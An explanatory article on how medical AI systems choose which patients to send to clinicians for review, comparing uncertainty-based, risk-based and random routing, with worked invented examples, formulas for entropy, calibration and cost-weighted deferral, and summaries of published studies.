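# Choosing which patients clinicians review: routing by uncertainty, by predicted risk and at random in medical AI

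## What does it mean to send a fixed share of patients to clinicians?

In medical AI, routing means choosing, for each patient, whether a computer model or a clinician decides the case. For example, a hospital with a model that detects tumours on scans can have its doctors review a fixed share of patients, such as one in five, instead of all or none, and leave the rest to the model. The difficulty is choosing which patients to send to the doctors. The hospital can select those with the least certain predictions, those with the highest predicted risk, or a random sample.

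Authors in this field write variously of escalation, referral and deferral. Here all of these words mean sending a patient to a clinician.

### How a rule picks the patients

The model first gives every patient a predicted risk, an estimate between 0 and 1 of the probability that the patient has or will develop the condition. A routing rule then puts the patients in order. Starting from the top, the hospital sends patients to a clinician until it reaches the review share, the fraction of patients its clinicians can review. The model alone classifies everyone else, the retained patients, by comparing each predicted risk with a cut-off.

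The rules differ only in how they order the patients. Uncertainty routing starts with the patients for whom the model's uncertainty measure is highest, risk routing starts with those at the highest predicted risk, and random routing shuffles the list. Random routing is a useful baseline because a competent clinician will catch some of the model's errors in any batch of patients. To improve on it, another rule has to catch more errors with the same number of reviews.

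An example with ten invented patients shows how much the choices can differ. With a 20% share, clinicians review two of them. Researchers measure uncertainty in several ways, and the example uses the simplest, which is how close the predicted risk is to 0.5, the point where both answers are equally likely according to the model.

| Patient | Predicted risk | Has the condition? | Model's answer at a cut-off of 0.5 | Rule that sends the patient |
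|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | no | no | |
| B | 0.04 | no | no | |
| C | 0.07 | no | no | random (one possible draw) |
| D | 0.11 | yes | no (wrong) | |
| E | 0.18 | no | no | |
| F | 0.30 | no | no | random (one possible draw) |
| G | 0.46 | yes | no (wrong) | uncertainty |
| H | 0.57 | no | yes (wrong) | uncertainty |
| I | 0.81 | yes | yes | risk |
| J | 0.94 | yes | yes | risk |

At the 20% share, uncertainty routing sends G and H, and risk routing sends I and J, with no patient in common. The overlap grows with the share. At 50%, uncertainty routing would send E, F, G, H and I, and risk routing would send F, G, H, I and J, with four patients in common. D is ill and the model misses it, but at the 20% share only random routing could send D. Uncertainty routing looks good in this example because two of the model's three errors have predictions near 0.5. The numbers are invented, and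 real models' errors may fall elsewhere.

### Thresholds, discrimination and calibration

The decision threshold is the cut-off that turns a predicted risk into a yes or a no. The table uses 0.5 for simplicity, but Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that the threshold should depend on how much medical harm each kind of mistake does. Their running example is ADNEX, a model that estimates, before surgery, the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its usual threshold is 10%. A surgeon who uses that threshold accepts up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one that treats a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%.

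Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model classifies as positive, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the model classifies as negative. In a test on 894 women, ADNEX at the 10% threshold classified 414 of the 434 malignant tumours as positive, a sensitivity of about 95%, and 296 of the 460 benign ones as negative, a specificity of about 64%. A higher threshold would have correctly classified more benign tumours but missed more malignant ones. In the invented table, the model correctly classifies two of the four ill patients and five of the six healthy ones.

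Discrimination depends only on how a model ranks patients by predicted risk, so it needs no threshold. It is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random patient with the condition has a higher predicted risk than a random patient without it. The AUROC is 0.5 for a random ordering and 1 for a perfect one. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91. In the invented table, the model correctly orders 20 of the 24 pairs of one ill and one healthy patient, so its AUROC is 0.83.

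Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Among patients given a risk of 20%, for example, about 20% should turn out to have the condition. A model can discriminate well and still be badly calibrated. In the ADNEX test, there were 23% more malignant tumours than the predicted risks implied, even though the AUROC was 0.91. Van Calster and colleagues give the extreme example of dividing every ADNEX risk by 100. The AUROC would not change, but even a woman who almost certainly had cancer would fall below the threshold for advanced surgery.

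Dividing all the risks by 100 would not change which women risk routing sends to clinicians, because their order stays the same. Uncertainty routing by closeness to 0.5 would send a different set than before. All risks would now lie below 0.01, so the highest would be closest to 0.5, and the rule would send the same women as risk routing. Calibration therefore affects whom uncertainty routing selects, at least with this simple measure.

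Van Calster and colleagues also warn that no AUROC cutoff separates useful models from useless ones, and that good discrimination and calibration together do not show that a model improves decisions.

### Abstaining, deferring and prioritising

Papers on routing use similar words for different tasks. In abstention, the model gives no answer and the evaluation excludes the case. In deferral, a human decides the case, and that decision counts as the system's answer. In prioritisation, clinicians review every patient, and the model changes only the order of review or the number of clinicians who review each patient.

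Popat and Ive (2023), in *Embracing the uncertainty in human–machine collaboration to support clinical decision-making*, distinguish the last two jobs with the words "triage" and "support". In triage, the clinician judges only the patients the model refers. In support, the clinician judges everyone, with the model as a check on the easy cases, and can give more attention to patients on whom the model is unsure or disagrees. *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, a study of ovarian ultrasound by Konuk, Welch and colleagues, describes a scheme that adds readers. A non-expert doctor and the model both assess each patient, and an expert decides when they disagree or when the model abstains. Good results at prioritising patients are weak evidence that deferral is safe, because clinicians still review every patient under prioritisation.

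In recent work on AI agents, *READY or Not* (2026) distinguishes an abstention that is itself a correct result, such as "indeterminate" for a case that really is indeterminate, from the decision to send a finished result to human review. *CRC-Router* (2026) describes a chest X-ray system that either accepts each finding or escalates it to a stronger model, another software agent or a human expert. Because the recipient is left open, *CRC-Router* cannot score what the recipient does and instead counts errors among accepted findings, as studies of abstention do.

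### From the reject option to deferral

This way of scoring has a long history. Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters and treated recognition as a statistical decision with separate weights for errors, rejections and correct answers. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. The rule rejects a case when the probability of the most likely class falls below a set level. If the machine's probabilities are exactly right, no other rule makes fewer errors at the same rejection rate. With two classes, the rule rejects the cases with probabilities nearest 0.5, so the uncertainty routing in the table is Chow's rule applied to patients.

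Later work on selective prediction kept the same structure but changed the vocabulary. *SelectiveNet* (2019) credits El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) with pairing a predictor with a selection function, and with the curve that plots selective risk against coverage. Coverage is the share of cases the predictor keeps, and selective risk is its average loss on those cases, or in the simplest version its error rate. Geifman and El-Yaniv brought the approach to deep networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). The user sets a tolerable error rate, and the method looks for a selection function that meets it while keeping as many cases as possible. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) also describes the "bounded-abstention" problem, which fixes a minimum coverage and minimises the error rate on the cases kept. A hospital with a 20% review share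 faces this problem at 80% coverage. It knows how many reviews it can pay for, but has no guarantee in advance of how many errors will remain.

None of these formulas accounts for the person who receives the rejected case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) included that person in *Predict Responsibly* and called their approach learning to defer. It penalizes the model for each case it passes on by the human's loss on that case, instead of by the fixed amount used in older methods. Madras and colleagues proved that the two objectives can be made identical when the human's loss is the same on every case, as it would be for an infallible expert. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) then developed estimators that *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) describes as consistent, meaning roughly that with enough data they approach the best available rule.

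### Three ways to score a routed system

The choice of score determines what a study can show. The narrowest score counts only errors among patients who are not sent to clinicians. In the invented table, the model alone makes three errors in ten patients. Uncertainty routing sends G and H to clinicians, which leaves one error among the other eight patients. Risk routing sends I and J, on whom the model was right, so all three errors remain among the other eight.

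Each rule leaves a different set of patients to be scored, so this score can change even when the model does not. The model's AUROC is 0.83 on all ten patients, 0.87 on the eight left by uncertainty routing and 0.67 on the eight left by risk routing. The last figure is low because risk routing removed the two ill patients who were easiest to rank. Popat and Ive found a related effect in real data. The AUROC of their best model dropped sharply once it had referred more than half the cases, even though its accuracy on the rest was about 95%. They attributed the drop to the near absence of false positives among the remaining cases. Konuk and colleagues object more broadly that if only error on retained patients counts, the best strategy appears to be abstaining on everyone.

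A fuller score counts errors across all patients and assumes that the clinician is always right. Uncertainty routing then leaves one error among the ten patients, and risk routing leaves three. Random routing leaves 2.4 on average, because each of the model's three errors has an 80% chance of not being selected for review. Under this assumption, comparisons between methods are fair when each sends the same number of patients to review. But the assumption favours reviewing more patients, because a clinician who is always right can only remove errors.

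*Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (2026) reports both of these scores. In the study, a language model works out the successive treatments patients received, and a clinician reviews some of the results. The study compares its own method of selecting patients with random selection, selection by the model's self-reported confidence, and an "oracle" that selects the patients the model got wrong. Each strategy selects the same number of patients per round, seven from a cohort of 100 in the main analysis. The two scores are accuracy among unreviewed patients and the number of unreviewed patients with an error as a share of the whole cohort. The clinician's answer replaces the model's for each reviewed patient and is also the standard of truth, so review cannot introduce a mistake.

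The most demanding score covers all patients and uses real clinicians' answers. If the clinician who receives G and H correctly clears H but misses the disease in G, two errors remain among the ten patients. Under risk routing, a clinician who wrongly clears I adds a fourth error to the three that the model made alone.

Konuk and colleagues write this score as a sum:

JRC(τ) = R_m(τ) + R_h(τ)

Here τ is coverage, the share of patients the model decides, and JRC is the joint risk, the error rate of model and doctors together. R_m and R_h are the model's and the doctors' errors, which sum to the joint risk if both are measured as shares of all patients. At τ = 1 the joint risk is the model's own error rate, and at τ = 0 it is the doctors'. Under random routing, the expected joint risk follows a straight line between those two values, and a useful rule has to fall below that line. For example,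 if the model errs on 30% of patients and doctors on 10%, sending a random 20% of patients to doctors gives an expected error rate of 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26%.

To draw such curves, a study needs clinicians' answers for every patient the rule might send. Konuk and colleagues used assessments by 66 doctors of ultrasound images from 3,652 patients, with about 14 doctors per examination and tissue diagnosis as the correct answer. They found that referring more patients eventually made the joint system worse, which neither of the other scores is designed to detect. They also argue that the usual metrics misjudge uncertainty methods. Temperature scaling, a simple recalibration of the model's probabilities, looked unimpressive on those metrics but beat the other methods at its best coverage when doctors' answers were included. Its advantage seems small, since it tied with an ordinary network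 on their own summary measure.

Some scores measure only the model, although they appear to cover the whole system. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes a "combined quality" measure, which is the probability that the model either keeps a case and gets it right or rejects a case it would have got wrong. A rejected mistake counts in the model's favour whether or not the person who receives the case can correct it.

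Popat and Ive trained language models to detect Alzheimer's disease from 474 transcripts of people describing a picture, and depression from 813 hospital discharge summaries. Each transcript had a single label, so they couldn't tell how often clinicians err, and they assumed that the human was always right. Under that assumption, performance over the whole dataset always improves as more cases are referred, which would mask the effect of referral on the model's own performance. They therefore scored only the cases the model kept, which is reasonable if the aim is to test an uncertainty measure. Referring the most uncertain 10% of cases could raise accuracy on the remaining cases by more than 3%.

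The discharge summaries had labels from at least two annotation teams, who disagreed on about one case in ten. Popat and Ive took the majority label as the truth and, where the teams disagreed, used the minority label as the clinician's answer. This simulated clinician was right about 90% of the time, a deliberately low figure. Performance on the retained cases again rose as the model referred more. Performance over all cases, including those the simulated clinician answered, stayed flat. The model was also right about 90% of the time, and the referral rule didn't consider which cases the clinician was likely to get wrong.

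## How does a model's uncertainty about a patient differ from the risk it predicts?

Researchers calculate the simplest measures of uncertainty from the predicted risk itself, written p here. The ten-patient example used the distance between p and 0.5, which is known as the margin:

margin = |p − 0.5|

A patient with a risk of 0.46 has a margin of 0.04, and a patient with a risk of 0.94 has a margin of 0.44.

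Binary entropy is the other common measure. It comes from information theory and expresses, in bits, how unpredictable a yes-or-no outcome is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit at a risk of 0.5, where the outcome is as unpredictable as a coin toss, and 0 at a risk of 0 or 1. It is 0.47 bits at a risk of 0.1 or 0.9, because swapping the risk p with 1 − p leaves the formula unchanged.

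Margin and entropy are both calculated from the predicted risk, p, alone. Entropy falls as p moves away from 0.5 in either direction, while margin grows, so ranking patients from highest to lowest entropy gives the same list as ranking them from smallest to largest margin. The two rankings can differ when there are three or more possible diagnoses, but for a yes-or-no condition it makes no difference which one a hospital uses. Routing by either measure therefore uses no information beyond p, which risk routing also uses, but it selects the patients with p closest to 0.5 instead of those with the highest p.

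### When both rules send the same patients

If no patient has a predicted risk above 0.5, the patients at highest risk are also those closest to 0.5, so routing by risk and routing by uncertainty send clinicians the same patients. If a few patients have predicted risks above 0.5, the two lists can differ by at most that number of patients.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 30 of them with predicted risks above 0.5, and can review 200. Risk routing selects those 30 and the 170 with the next-highest risks. Uncertainty routing also selects those 170, because only the 30 patients above 0.5 could be closer to 0.5 than they are. The two lists therefore share at least 170 patients. This often happens with a calibrated model for a rare disease, because it gives few patients a high risk. But in the ten-patient table, three patients had risks above 0.5 and clinicians reviewed only two, so the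 lists could differ completely.

Entropy is highest at a predicted risk of 0.5, which may not be the threshold for a clinical decision. ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, is usually used with a 10% threshold. A woman with a predicted risk of 0.11 is much closer to that threshold than one with a risk of 0.46, although her prediction has lower entropy. A hospital could measure distance from 0.1 instead, but that measure would still depend only on the predicted risk.

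### What the spread of predictions adds

A predicted risk can also be unstable, meaning that a slightly different training dataset would have produced a different number. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, distinguish this instability from closeness to 50%. They resampled a heart-disease dataset 1,000 times and fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, to each resample. One patient had a predicted risk of 55%, with a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points across the 1,000 models. Another had a predicted risk of 65%, with a standard deviation of 15.3 points. The second patient's prediction is therefore less stable, even though the first patient's is closer to 50% and so more uncertain by margin.

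Training a neural network 1,000 times usually takes too much computation. Monte Carlo dropout gets a spread of predictions from a single network. Dropout sets a random selection of the network's units to zero at each training step, so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally switch it off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on. The same scan then goes through the network many times, and each pass sets a different random selection of units to zero and gives a slightly different risk. The average of these risks serves as the predicted risk, and their standard deviation measures the uncertainty.

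Gal and Ghahramani showed mathematically that this procedure approximates a Bayesian calculation, which averages over many possible models according to how well each agrees with the training data. They did this work because a network can give a probability of 1 to a case far from anything in its training data, so a high probability alone is poor evidence that the network has learned about such cases. They suggested passing uncertain inputs to a human, for example in a post office that sorts letters by zip code.

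A deep ensemble uses several complete networks, five by default in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016). All five learn from the same data, but each starts from different random weights and sees the training cases in a different random order, so they end up as somewhat different models. The average of their probabilities is the predicted risk, and the disagreement among them is the spread. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried training each network on its own resample of the data, as Kompa and colleagues did with logistic regression, but performance got worse. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct cases, and neural networks usually benefit from more data.

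Five networks take about five times as much computation to train and run as one. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey of these methods, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) report that ensembles generally outperform dropout, especially when new cases differ from the training data. They favour the explanation that networks with different starting points settle on very different solutions, while dropout's variants all stay close to one. Dropout therefore tends to understate uncertainty about unfamiliar cases. They add that the advantage of ensembles narrows once the individual networks are well calibrated.

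### Splitting entropy into ambiguity and lack of knowledge

With several predictions for each patient, researchers can split the entropy in two. Write p₁ to p_M for the risks from M models, and p̄ for their mean. Then

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(pₘ) + I

The left side is the total entropy. The first term on the right is the expected entropy, the average of the models' individual entropies. Researchers usually interpret it as aleatoric uncertainty, which is ambiguity in the case itself, such as from a blurred scan, that more training data would not remove. The remaining term, I, is the mutual information, which is zero when all the models make the same prediction and grows as their predictions diverge. Researchers interpret it as epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that more training data could reduce. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) points out that the entropy of a single ordinary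 network captures only the aleatoric part, since there are no other predictions to compare with its own.

Two invented patients, K and L, show the difference. Both have a mean risk of 0.5 across five models.

| | Patient K | Patient L |
|---|---|---|
| Risks from the five models | 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.50, 0.80, 0.90 |
| Mean risk | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Standard deviation | 0.01 | 0.32 |
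| Total entropy (bits) | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Expected entropy (aleatoric) | 0.999 | 0.676 |
| Mutual information (epistemic) | 0.001 | 0.324 |

All five models predict a risk close to 0.5 for patient K. For patient L, two models predict a low risk and two a high one, but the mean is still 0.5 and doesn't reflect the disagreement. Mean risk, margin and total entropy are identical for the two patients, while standard deviation, mutual information and expected entropy differ.

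Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) point out in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that total entropy depends only on the mean of the models' predictions, so it is the same for both patients. A hospital that trains five networks and sends clinicians the patients with the highest total entropy is therefore still ranking patients by how close their mean risk is to 0.5. Averaging five networks may give a better estimate of the risk, but the ranking ignores how much the networks disagree. To use the disagreement, the hospital has to rank by mutual information or standard deviation, or combine one of them with the mean risk.

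Wimmer and colleagues also doubt that the two parts measure what their names suggest. The expected entropy for L is 0.68 bits, averaged over five models that cannot all be right. The real ambiguity is 0.47 bits if L's true risk is 0.9, and 1 bit if it is 0.5. They argue that the real ambiguity can be higher or lower than the expected entropy.

Mutual information has a different problem. It reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half the models predict a risk of 0 and the other half predict a risk of 1. It is only about 0.28 bits when the predicted risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which is how statisticians often represent complete ignorance. Wimmer and colleagues think the even spread should score higher, because a learner who has narrowed the risk down to two values knows more than one who has ruled out nothing.

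The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on what data the model receives, which is why Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modelling convention. Suppose two tumours look identical on ultrasound but a blood test would tell them apart. For a model that receives only ultrasound images, the uncertainty is aleatoric, because more of those images wouldn't reduce it. If the hospital adds the blood test, much of that uncertainty disappears.

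### Does the spread help to find errors?

*Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents* (Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the spread adds any information to the predicted risk. The researchers trained a network on 137,593 chest radiographs to detect eight findings, including fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart. They took the predicted risk from a single pass with dropout off and measured the spread as the standard deviation across 30 passes with dropout on. They counted a prediction as an error if it fell on the opposite side of 0.5 from the radiologist's label.

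Hauke and colleagues measured error detection with an AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. This differs from the AUROC for discrimination. The margin alone achieved 0.74, and combining it with the dropout spread raised this to 0.77. The gain before rounding was 0.023 (95% confidence interval 0.014 to 0.033). Out of 1,000 pairs of one wrong and one correct prediction, the combined score would put about 23 more in the right order than the margin alone. The spread therefore added some information about errors, but most of the combined score's ability to detect them was already available from the predicted risk.

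Hauke and colleagues also gave the results to an AI agent built on the language model GPT-5.1, which either accepted each finding or escalated it for further checks. Among findings with above-median spread, the agent accepted a wrong answer on 8.5% when given the raw risks and spreads, but on only 2.7% when given a simple warning flag calculated from them. The rate fell partly because the agent escalated 84% of these findings with the flag, up from 66%, and an escalated finding could not count as a wrong acceptance. A hospital that reviews a fixed share of findings couldn't increase its reviews in this way. The data came from one institution, and no clinicians took part in the agent experiment.

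One possible reason for the small gain is that dropout captures only part of the uncertainty about a patient. An ovarian-cancer study shows how large the rest can be. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) trained 59,400 models at each of three training sizes and applied them all to the same 100 patients. They varied the type of model, the handling of missing data, the definition of tumour size and the hospital that supplied the training patients, and they trained each combination of these choices on 100 random samples.

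The 95% range for each patient is the distance between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of that patient's risk estimates. The table gives the average range across the 100 patients.

| Training patients | 95% range when only the training sample varies | 95% range when the modelling choices and data source also vary |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| 2,000 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.39 |

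More training data almost eliminated the variation due to sampling but barely reduced the total variation. For the most extreme patient, the estimates from models trained on 10,000 patients covered nearly the whole scale from 0 to 1. At a surgery threshold of 0.1, an average of 11% of those models would have led to a different decision from the majority, compared with 1% when only the sample varied. The models discriminated well throughout, with an average AUROC of 0.92 or 0.93, so that measure did not show how much they disagreed about individual patients.

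Dropout and deep ensembles keep the data source, the definitions and the type of model fixed, so their spread is probably closer to the smaller figures in the table. At a hospital with a large dataset, five networks could predict similar risks for a patient whose predicted risk would be very different under another reasonable set of choices. Some of the variation is avoidable, however, because the 59,400 models included weak ones that a hospital might reject after testing, with AUROCs as low as 0.83 even at the largest training size. Most of the training patients were synthetic, generated from the records of 1,022 real ones. Barreñada and colleagues still think that abstaining based on sampling variation alone may be a good start.

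### Learning uncertainty from expert disagreement

Another approach is to estimate the ambiguity of a case from how much doctors disagree about it. Khalin, Zaychenkova and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling*, did this with variance instead of entropy. For a yes-or-no condition, the variance splits in a similar way:

p̄(1 − p̄) = (1/M) Σ pₘ(1 − pₘ) + (1/M) Σ (pₘ − p̄)²

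The aleatoric part is the average of pₘ(1 − pₘ), and the epistemic part is the variance of the models' predictions. For patient L, the aleatoric part is 0.15 and the epistemic part is 0.10, which gives a total of 0.25. As with entropy, the total depends only on the mean risk if both parts come from the same ensemble.

Khalin and colleagues estimated epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty with different ensembles. They trained the first on ordinary yes-or-no labels and used the disagreement among its networks as the epistemic part. They then copied those networks, trained the copies further on the experts' votes, and used them to estimate the aleatoric part. If the experts split evenly on an image, for example, the training target was 0.5 instead of 0 or 1. The sum of the two parts can reflect ambiguity that the ordinary labels don't record, and no expert has to vote on a new patient.

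They tested the method on blood-typing images and on multiple-choice questions about biomedical research. Six experts voted on each image, and two voted on each question. The table gives the AUROC for detecting errors.

| Uncertainty measure | Blood-typing images | Research questions |
|---|---|---|
| Single model's probability | 0.889 | 0.693 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.852 | 0.671 |
| Ensemble disagreement alone | 0.888 | 0.702 |
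| Total variance, ordinary ensemble | 0.900 | 0.709 |
| Total variance with expert-trained ensemble | 0.942 | 0.732 |

Ensemble disagreement alone did about as well as one model's probability, and dropout did worse. This is compatible with the chest X-ray result, because Hauke and colleagues added the dropout spread to the margin, whereas Khalin and colleagues scored dropout on its own. The expert votes gave the clearest improvement. On the blood-typing images, leaving out the ensemble disagreement made error selection only moderately worse, while leaving out the expert-trained part more than doubled the shortfall from perfect selection.

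The experts' quality mattered more than their number. When Khalin and colleagues used the votes directly, the best expert's votes alone gave nearly as good results as all six experts' votes together. The weakest expert's votes gave worse results than a single network with no expert input.

Khalin and colleagues also tried a version that needs less computation, in which one ensemble learns from both kinds of label. When it set aside the most uncertain 20% of the blood-typing images, the error rate on the rest fell from 3.43% to 0.41%. For the images set aside, they replaced real reviewers with a formula that assumes an expert settles 95.6% of them without error and repeats the test for the others.

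## Which patients should be reviewed if the number of reviews is fixed?

An uncertainty measure can pick out patients on whom the model is likely to be wrong, but a review helps only if the clinician does better on those patients than the model. The gain from reviewing patient i is therefore

gainᵢ = mᵢ − hᵢ

where mᵢ is the model's expected loss on that patient and hᵢ is the clinician's. A loss is a number that stands for the harm of an answer. In the simplest version it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the expected loss is the probability of an error. If the model has a 30% chance of being wrong about a patient and the clinician has a 10% chance, the gain is 0.2 errors.

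For the hospital as a whole,

total expected loss = (sum of mᵢ over all patients) − (sum of gainᵢ over reviewed patients)

The first sum is the model's loss with no reviews, so it is the same whichever patients the clinicians review. A hospital that can pay for 40 reviews therefore does best by reviewing the 40 patients with the largest gains.

Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021) proved a general version of this result in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*. For any model and any limit on the share of patients sent to humans, the best rule sends each patient whose gain exceeds a cut-off set by the limit. The cut-off is never below zero, so the rule leaves reviews unused when the clinician would do worse than the model on everyone who remains. Okati and colleagues also warn against replacing clinicians' varied answers with one average answer when estimating hᵢ. If two of five doctors would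 miss a tumour, the majority is right, but a patient who sees one of the five at random still has a 40% chance of a missed tumour.

In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019), Raghu, Blumer and colleagues had already applied the same difference to retinal photographs used to diagnose diabetic eye disease. Doctors alone made errors on about 5.5% of the images and the model alone on about 4%. The doctors were less likely than the model to be wrong on only about 5% of images, but the best division of the images between them lowered the error rate to about 3.5%. Part of the improvement came from extra readings, because the total number of doctors' readings was fixed and each image the model handled alone freed a reading for a harder one. Ranking images by p(1 − p), which gives the same order as uncertainty routing, also beat the doctors alone and the model alone. Using separate estimates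 of the model's and the doctors' errors did better still.

### Why the patients nearest 0.5 come first

Uncertainty routing ignores the clinician, so it can only be the best rule if the clinician's error rate doesn't affect the order of the gains. Suppose that the clinician is wrong with the same probability, e, on every patient, although real error rates vary. Suppose also that missed cases and false alarms count equally and that the predicted risks are calibrated. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model answers yes when p is at least 0.5 and is then wrong with probability 1 − p. Otherwise it answers no and is wrong with probability p. Both cases fit one formula:

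mᵢ = 0.5 − |pᵢ − 0.5|

Now suppose the hospital reviews patient A, with a risk of 0.9, and leaves patient B, with a risk of 0.6, to the model. The model would be wrong about A with probability 0.1 and about B with probability 0.4. If the clinician reviews B instead of A, the model's expected errors fall by 0.3. The clinician's expected errors don't change, because one patient adds e whoever it is. In general, replacing A with B changes the expected number of errors by

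|p_B − 0.5| − |p_A − 0.5|

which is negative whenever B is closer to 0.5. The hospital can therefore improve any list that leaves out a patient in favour of someone further from 0.5. The only list it cannot improve is the one with the patients closest to 0.5, which is the list that uncertainty routing produces.

Chow's rule abstains on the same patients, and *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi, 2019) extends it to allow for ties. When several patients are equally close to 0.5 and there are too few reviews for all of them, the optimal rule is to choose among them at random. The width of the band around 0.5 depends on how predicted risks are spread across patients, and a hospital can estimate it from past patients without knowing their diagnoses.

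The proof assumes that the predicted risks are correct, but calibration guarantees this only on average. Uncertainty routing is the best rule among those that use only the predicted risk. A rule with more information, such as the spread of an ensemble's predictions, might find the one in five patients who is ill among those with a predicted risk of 0.2. Hauke and colleagues, for example, got a small improvement from adding the dropout spread to the margin.

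An invented hospital with 1,000 patients and a calibrated model shows the size of the differences.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Ill | Model's answer at a cut-off of 0.5 | Model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 700 | 14 | no | 14 |
| 0.20 | 200 | 40 | no | 40 |
| 0.50 | 60 | 30 | yes | 30 |
| 0.90 | 40 | 36 | yes | 4 |
| All | 1,000 | 120 | | 88 |

The hospital can pay for 40 reviews, and we first assume that the expert is always right. Uncertainty routing sends the expert 40 of the 60 patients with a predicted risk of 0.50, which removes 20 errors on average. Risk routing sends the 40 patients at 0.90 and removes 4. Random selection removes about 3.5, because the model is wrong about 8.8% of all patients. Patients at 0.20 account for the most errors, but reviewing 40 of them would remove only 8, because the model is right about four in five of them.

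If the clinician errs in 10% of cases, 40 reviews add 4 errors whichever patients the hospital selects. Uncertainty routing then removes a net 16 errors, risk routing removes none, and a random draw adds 0.5, which makes the system slightly worse than the model alone. The three rules rank in the same order as before, as the proof requires. The gain from review is positive only for the 260 patients at 0.20 and 0.50, so a hospital with more than 260 reviews should leave the rest unused even if they are free.

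*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) reports the same effect in a simulation with environmental data. The model alone was right in 92.7% of cases. When it deferred without accounting for the reviewer's errors, accuracy rose to 93.6% with a reviewer who was right 95% of the time, but fell to 91.3% with one who was right 90% of the time.

Poor calibration at high predicted risks can also make risk routing look good for a reason that would disappear after recalibration. If only 24 of the 40 patients with a predicted risk of 0.90 were ill, the model would be wrong about 16 of them. Risk routing with a perfect expert would remove those 16 errors, almost as many as uncertainty routing would.

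### When a missed case costs more than a false alarm

Write c_FN for the cost of missing an ill patient (a false negative) and c_FP for the cost of a false alarm (a false positive). If the model answers no for a patient with risk p, the expected cost is p × c_FN. If it answers yes, the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. The two are equal at the threshold

t = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

and the model should answer yes at or above it. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 20%, but not below that. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy, since 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2. The 10% threshold for ADNEX implies a ratio of nine to one.

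The model's expected loss is now

mᵢ = pᵢ × c_FN below t, and (1 − pᵢ) × c_FP at or above t

The value of reviewing a patient rises with predicted risk up to the threshold t and falls above it. The most valuable patients to review are therefore those near t, for whom answering yes and answering no have about the same expected harm. Their risks are near 0.5 only when false positives and false negatives are equally harmful.

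Suppose a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm in the hospital with 1,000 patients. The threshold is then a predicted risk of 0.1, so the model now classifies the patients at 0.20 as ill. It still misses 14 ill patients at 0.02, and it raises 194 false alarms, 160 of them at 0.20. If each false alarm counts as 1 and each missed case as 9, the total harm is 126 + 194 = 320.

With a perfect expert, 40 reviews of patients at 0.20 would save 32. Uncertainty routing saves 20 if it still measures closeness to 0.5, a random draw saves 12.8, and risk routing saves 4. Risk routing was slightly better than a random draw when the hospital counted errors equally, but it is much worse here because every error at 0.90 is a false alarm. A random draw sometimes finds a missed case, which counts as much as nine false alarms.

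A hospital needs to rank patients by expected loss or set separate lower and upper cut-offs, because expected loss changes nine times as fast below the new threshold as above it. The best band of patients therefore extends further above the threshold than below it. For example, it could run from 0.05 to 0.55, since the expected loss is 0.45 at both ends. Sending the patients closest to the threshold would save only 7.2, because that rule would start with patients at a risk of 0.02, which is 0.08 away, before those at 0.20, which is 0.10 away. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes methods that set separate cut-offs, including one by Pietraszek that minimises the cost-weighted errors while keeping the rejection rate below a limit.

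Unequal costs also change the effect of a fallible clinician. A clinician who errs on 10% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones has a constant error rate, but those errors cost more among patients who are likely to be ill. The clinician's expected loss is

hᵢ = 0.1 × 9 × pᵢ + 0.1 × (1 − pᵢ)

which is 0.26 at a risk of 0.20, 0.50 at 0.50 and 0.82 at 0.90. Forty reviews at 0.20 now save 21.6. Uncertainty routing saves nothing, because the clinician's expected loss at 0.50 equals the model's. Risk routing raises the total cost by 28.8, since the clinician would wrongly clear some very sick patients whom the model had correctly identified. A random draw saves about 5.

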